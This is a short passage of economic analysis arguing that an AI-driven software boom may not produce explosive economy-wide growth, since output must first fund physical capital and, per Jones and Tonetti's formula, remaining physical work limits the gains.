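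The feedback loop through the whole economy is also much slower than the loop inside a software company. In the formula for long-run growth, β raises growth because output pays for more research machines. Firms first have to produce that output by putting better models to work, and then use it to build data centres, laboratories and power stations. Most of this takes longer than a year of faster progress on benchmarks.

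Software might improve explosively while most of the economy grows much more slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, the remaining physical work keeps the gain in output small, however productive machines become at cognitive tasks. Such machines would produce a lasting rise in growth only if people used them to keep finding better ways of doing physical work.
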